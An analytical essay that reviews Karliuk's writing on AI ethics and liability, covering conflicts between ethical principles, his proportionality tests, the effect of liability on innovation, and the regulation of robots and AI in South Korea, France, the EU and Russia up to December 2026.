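The four principles come from medicine. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made them famous in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, and people have argued about them ever since. As Heuser and colleagues recount, the philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert objected that the principles have no systematic relationship to each other and therefore cannot guide anyone through a practical conflict, where two principles often support different choices. John Arras objected that people learn what is right from familiar cases rather than from abstract principles. Defenders reply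 that the principles can work well when combined with moral intuition about the case at hand.

The self-driving car illustrates the critics' point. Beneficence might favour the passenger, because the car is there to serve them. Non-maleficence might favour the pedestrian, because the car would otherwise run them over. Autonomy also seems to favour the pedestrian, who did not choose to be near the car, whereas the passenger chose to get into it. Justice could mean several things. *AI4People* (2018), an ethical framework for AI based on earlier declarations, found the principle used in connection with ending discrimination, sharing prosperity and protecting social insurance. None of these uses determines where the car should steer. Karliuk lists the principles without asking what an engineer should do when they conflict.

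Engineers may also need more help than doctors. Heuser and colleagues cite Brent Mittelstadt's argument that doctors have a shared professional history, licensing and review committees to help them put principles into practice, while AI developers have much less of this and do not owe the same duties to the people they affect.

### Karliuk's later answer: proportionality

Karliuk took up the problem of conflicting principles himself a few years later, after moving from Moscow to Paris. A profile by Atlas Corps, a fellowship organisation, from his time at HSE–Skolkovo describes him as finishing a doctorate in law at Ghent University. Thai's announcement of a conference of the Brussels AI institute FARI introduces him as a programme specialist in social and human sciences at UNESCO.

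In *Proportionality principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, a commentary in the 2023 volume of the journal *AI and Ethics*, Karliuk observes that the many sets of AI principles make it unclear which should have priority. He proposes three tests for justifying the use of a particular AI method: necessity, desirability and suitability. He thinks people could also use these tests to decide whether to use AI for a purpose at all.

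The idea is an old one in law. As *Articulating the need to minimize moral incursions in research* explains, an EU measure must be suitable and necessary for achieving its aim, and must not burden the individual excessively. Suitability and necessity carry over to AI easily. Desirability, which is not one of the EU's terms, most naturally covers the remaining question of whether the result justifies the burden on people and society. Karliuk's concerns include the environmental harm of the dominant AI methods, so a large model could fail a test that a smaller one would pass.

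The sentencing program COMPAS is suitable only if it predicts reoffending well enough for the decision in question, and a prediction of reoffending is little help in judging how severe a punishment somebody deserves. The program is necessary only if nothing less harmful would work as well. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, which was right roughly two-thirds of the time. A court could publish such a formula in full. If the formula would work as well with less harm, the secret program fails the necessity test, and nobody has to decide whether its benefits outweigh the loss of transparency.

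This also illustrates one of Karliuk's more useful claims, that some apparent conflicts between principles are false dichotomies. Wisconsin could probably have had predictions that were both accurate and open, even though it seemed to have to choose. However, the simple formula would not remove the problem of unequal error rates. People would still have to decide whether using it was desirable, and the tests include no scale for judging that.

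Karliuk states that his commentary does not interpret the principle "Proportionality and Do No Harm" in the UNESCO recommendation, and that his views are not necessarily UNESCO's. His views are still close to those of UNESCO, which also accepts that principles may conflict in practice and calls for an assessment of the context that takes proportionality into account. Under UNESCO's principle, an AI method should be appropriate and proportional to a legitimate aim, respect the recommendation's basic values, suit the context, and rest on rigorous science.

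The main difference is that UNESCO's conditions include fixed limits. A method must not violate human rights, however useful it is, and the statement against social scoring has no exception for large benefits. Karliuk sets the "do no harm" part aside in his commentary, though he recognises that it can guide the balancing of other principles.

UNESCO also wants humans to make the final decision where life and death may be at stake. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres in a second, so nobody could consult a human during the crash. People would have to decide beforehand, when they write the software and the traffic rules, as German legislators did when they prohibited weighing victims by personal characteristics.

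## What case does the essay make for regulation, and what became of the laws it describes?

Lawmakers can leave some ethical dilemmas open, but they have less room to do so with compensation, because someone has to bear the cost of every accident. Karliuk finds fault with each existing category, but also worries that strict rules would slow the introduction of AI and that liability for programmers or users could slow innovation. Lawmakers therefore need to keep looking for a balance, and they should decide on their goals in order to find it.

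The worry about innovation applies to almost every option, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. If nobody in the business pays, the pedestrian from the courtyard has to cover the 1,000,000 roubles herself. Karliuk doesn't endorse that outcome, but he doesn't propose another rule. He suggests that liability for programmers or users might be "more effective", but doesn't say at what.

Karliuk is right that who should be liable depends on the goal. Lawmakers who mainly want the pedestrian to be paid would make the courier firm strictly liable and require it to insure, since she can easily find the firm. If they mainly want safer robots, they might make the manufacturer pay, since it can redesign them.

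The English text attributes the slowdown to "unexpected" liability risks, whereas in the Russian Karliuk calls the risks large and unpredictable. The Russian wording is more useful because size and unpredictability are different problems. An insurer can cover a large risk if it can estimate it, but will struggle to price an unpredictable one.

### Does liability slow innovation?

Suppose each delivery robot has a 5% chance of causing one accident over its working life, and the accident would cost 1,000,000 roubles. The expected harm is 50,000 roubles per robot. A better sensor would cost 20,000 roubles and cut the chance to 2%, which reduces the expected harm to 20,000 roubles. A strictly liable manufacturer will install the sensor, because spending 20,000 roubles lowers its expected liability by 30,000. A manufacturer that never pays for accidents has much less reason to install it.

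The robot now costs about 40,000 roubles more, and some courier firms won't buy it. That slows adoption, but those firms would have bought the robot only because pedestrians were covering part of its cost. Liability does more damage to innovation when courts award more than the actual harm, or when nobody can estimate the 5%, which may be hard to estimate for a machine that keeps learning.

The research on other industries is mixed. A 1993 study of American manufacturers by the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that higher expected liability costs were associated with more research and more new products when those costs were low or moderate, but with less of both when they were very high. They estimated that liability at the average level increased research intensity by about 15%.

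Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in 2017 that when American states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, inventors patented fewer medical devices. One likely reason is that doctors had less to gain from devices that prevent mistakes.

But Galasso and Luo also supplied some of the best evidence for Karliuk's worry. Around 1990, patients with failed jaw implants sued the manufacturer, Vitek. When Vitek went bankrupt, they sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material. Large suppliers then withdrew from the implant market, and Galasso and Luo found in 2022 that innovation in implants had fallen sharply. The suppliers earned too little from implants to justify the risk of enormous lawsuits. A firm that sells a cheap software component to robot manufacturers could be in a similar position.

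So liability can slow innovation, as Karliuk writes, but it can also encourage it, depending largely on the size of the risk and who bears it. These studies cover American factories and medical devices, so it would be rash to use their figures to estimate the effect on AI.

Another argument for regulation is that it builds trust. The European Commission's *AI Act* page presents rules for trustworthy AI as a way to strengthen uptake, investment and innovation. This is plausible, since a hospital may be more willing to buy a surgical robot if it knows who will pay when something goes wrong. But this is what the Commission hopes will happen, and there is better evidence that liability makes products safer than that it makes people trust them.

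### South Korea and France

Karliuk gives three examples of regulation, and in 2018 none of them settled who pays for an accident. The South Korean and French examples were mainly programmes to promote an industry, and the European one was a request for legislation.

South Korea's 2008 law on intelligent robots requires the government to draw up a plan for the industry every five years. It covers machines that perceive their surroundings, recognise the circumstances and move by themselves, according to Vasiliev, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical and legal aspects of the use of artificial intelligence*. Amendments in force since November 2023 allow delivery robots to use pavements if they have a safety certificate, and require their operators to carry insurance for injuries and damage. If a Korean courier firm owed a pedestrian compensation, its insurance would therefore cover it.

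The country's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is broader. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with certain kinds of AI and must label AI-generated content. Operators of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care and lending, must manage risks and keep humans in control. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly €20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act combines support for the industry with duties meant to build trust, but it leaves compensation to the general law.

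The French strategy of March 2018 promised €1.5 billion over five years. Its four sectors were health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. The English text omits the word "defence", which matters more now than in 2018 because the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

France announced a second phase of its AI strategy in November 2021, worth about €2.2 billion including private money, and a third in February 2025. At an AI summit in Paris that month, President Macron announced €109 billion in planned investment, mostly private and largely for data centres. None of this is liability law. A 2021 French ordinance on automated cars, which did change the law on responsibility, might have been a better example for Karliuk than the strategy. Under the ordinance, the manufacturer, rather than the driver, can be criminally liable for offences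 committed while the automated system is driving as intended.

### What the European Parliament asked for

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) was a formal request to the European Commission, which alone could propose the legislation and was free to refuse. Karliuk correctly describes the resolution as non-binding, but his summary presents several of its requests as firmer or simpler than they were.

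Karliuk defines a smart robot as one that gains autonomy through sensors or connections, has at least a minor physical form, adapts to its environment and is not alive. The Parliament also listed an optional fifth criterion, learning from experience. Karliuk leaves it out, which is odd in an essay about machines that learn. The physical criterion excludes pure software, so the sentencing program COMPAS would not count as a smart robot, however much harm it did.

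Karliuk writes that an EU agency would manage a register of advanced robots. The Parliament asked for registration only for categories that needed it, and asked the Commission to investigate whether an agency should run the register.

The Parliament left the Commission to choose between two approaches to liability. Under strict liability, the victim would have to prove only that damage occurred and that the robot's harmful functioning caused it. Under "risk management", liability would fall on whoever was best placed to reduce the risk, even if that person had not been careless. The Parliament also wanted liability to reflect how much instruction a robot had received and how autonomous it was. Karliuk reports this but leaves out its main consequence, that the longer somebody trained a robot, the greater the trainer's responsibility should be. It would be hard to separate what a trainer taught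 the robot from what it learned by itself, and the Parliament warned against confusing the two.

Karliuk describes the proposed compulsory insurance as a scheme for robot users, but the Parliament suggested that producers or owners should take out the insurance, and its annex mentions only producers. A compensation fund would pay where there was no insurance. One option was to limit the liability of companies and users who contributed to a fund, which would have addressed much of Karliuk's concern about large and unpredictable risks.

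| Request in 2017 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Common definition of a smart robot | None; the AI Act covers AI systems with or without a body |
| Register of advanced robots | None for robots as such; a database for certain high-risk AI systems |
| EU agency for robotics and AI | None; the Commission has an AI Office, and national authorities meet in an AI Board |
| Strict liability or risk management | Liability without fault for manufacturers of defective products, but no special rule for operators |
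| Compulsory insurance | No general EU duty |
| Compensation fund | No EU fund; member states may set up their own schemes |

The database comes from the European Union's *Article 49 Registration* (2024), part of the AI Act. Providers must register most of the high-risk systems in the act's Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The Parliament had roughly in mind a register that would let a pedestrian hit by a robot look up the robot and find its insurer, but this database can't be used that way.

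In 2020 the Parliament tried again with a draft regulation that would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and required them to carry insurance. The Commission did not adopt that model either.

### The new product liability rules

Most of what the EU did enact on compensation is in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive on defective products. Karliuk never discusses product liability, although the 2017 resolution does, and this is a serious gap in his survey of models. The 1985 directive already made manufacturers pay even when they were not at fault. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* page describes the aim of these rules since 1985 as a fair balance between consumers and producers.

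If the courier firm operates in Lyon and uses a robot put on the market in 2027, the pedestrian can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but she must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, the court must consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product. This partly answers Pagallo's doubt about whether a machine's capacity to adapt can count as a defect. The manufacturer remains responsible for unsafe learned behaviour, though a court could decide that a particular robot was safe enough.

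The directive treats software as a product in its own right. A manufacturer also can't avoid liability by proving that a defect appeared after the sale if the defect is due to software or a missing safety update still within the manufacturer's control.

The pedestrian will probably know very little about how the robot works. If she presents a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

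Its most interesting defence, which is close to Karliuk's original problem, spares the manufacturer from paying if it proves that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the robot. Showing that its own engineers failed to foresee the courtyard route is not enough. How courts will apply this to learning machines is uncertain, and a reading that favours manufacturers would return much of the risk to the victim.

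The directive makes other concessions to innovation. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also allows a small software firm to agree with a manufacturer that uses its component that the manufacturer will not seek to recover compensation from the firm. This reduces the kind of risk that drove suppliers out of the implant market, though victims can still sue the small firm directly.

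The rules apply to products that enter the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have meant the 10th, so the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed it to "after 8 December". Older products remain under the 1985 rules. Member states have to write the directive into national law, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet sent its bill to parliament.

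### The withdrawn directive and the gaps

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped people sue for negligence under national law, for instance when a courier firm ignored warnings about its robot. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the negligence had caused the harmful output.

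This leaves gaps. The product liability directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), and the new directive would not change that. A manufacturer also has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service, which may protect a company whose system does damage during testing. Accidents of this kind are one reason for the renewed debate about liability that Jahangir (2026) describes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

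Members of the European Parliament argued about a new AI liability law in October 2026. In Stanciuc's report, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026), the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba calls the withdrawal a big mistake, and the Green Kim van Sparrentak compares harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replies that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. In February 2017, however, her EPP Group had called for new civil law rules in *AI* (2017), both to boost innovation and to deal with liability.

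Kokalari's reply doesn't meet the point about compensation. The AI Act is mainly about preventing harm, and it gives the injured pedestrian no right to damages. Much of it is also not in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The dates are now as follows, according to the European Commission's timeline and its answers to common questions:

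- 2 February 2025: the first prohibitions, including the one on social scoring
- 2 August 2025: duties for providers of general-purpose models
- 2 August 2026: most transparency duties and the start of enforcement
- 2 December 2027: high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment
- 2 August 2028: high-risk AI in products under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices

The omnibus also moved machinery to its own sector's rules (see *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*), which would probably govern much of a delivery robot's safety. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* finds that the EU's machinery regulation covers some aspects of how people and robots interact but falls short of what the Parliament wanted in 2017.

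### Russia

Karliuk relies on the Russian Civil Code but doesn't describe any Russian plans for regulating AI, although one existed. In 2017 the company Grishin Robotics commissioned a draft law on robots. Arkhipov and Naumov, whose article Karliuk cites, helped write it. Vasiliev and colleagues explain that the draft treated some robots as property and others as "robot-agents" with a special legal personality. They objected that it didn't clearly distinguish a robot's liability as a legal person from liability for it as property. The draft never became law, and in 2019 they still described Russian regulation of AI as a vacuum.

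Russia has since regulated AI mostly through experiments. A 2020 law allows companies to test digital technologies under temporary exemptions from ordinary rules. Amendments in force since January 2025 require participants to insure their liability for harm to people's lives, health or property, including harm caused by AI. They also provide for a commission to investigate such harm. The amendments are close to what the European Parliament asked for in 2017, but they apply only within the experiments.

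Elsewhere, the national AI strategy gives priority to speed. Pomozova and Litvak (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition*, quote its statement that better regulation and ethical norms should not hinder the pace of AI development. Outside the experiments there seems to be no special rule on compensation for harm caused by AI, so the Moscow pedestrian's claim would still depend on whether a court considered the robot a source of increased danger. Even if she won, the firm might be unable to pay, because there is no general duty to insure delivery robots.
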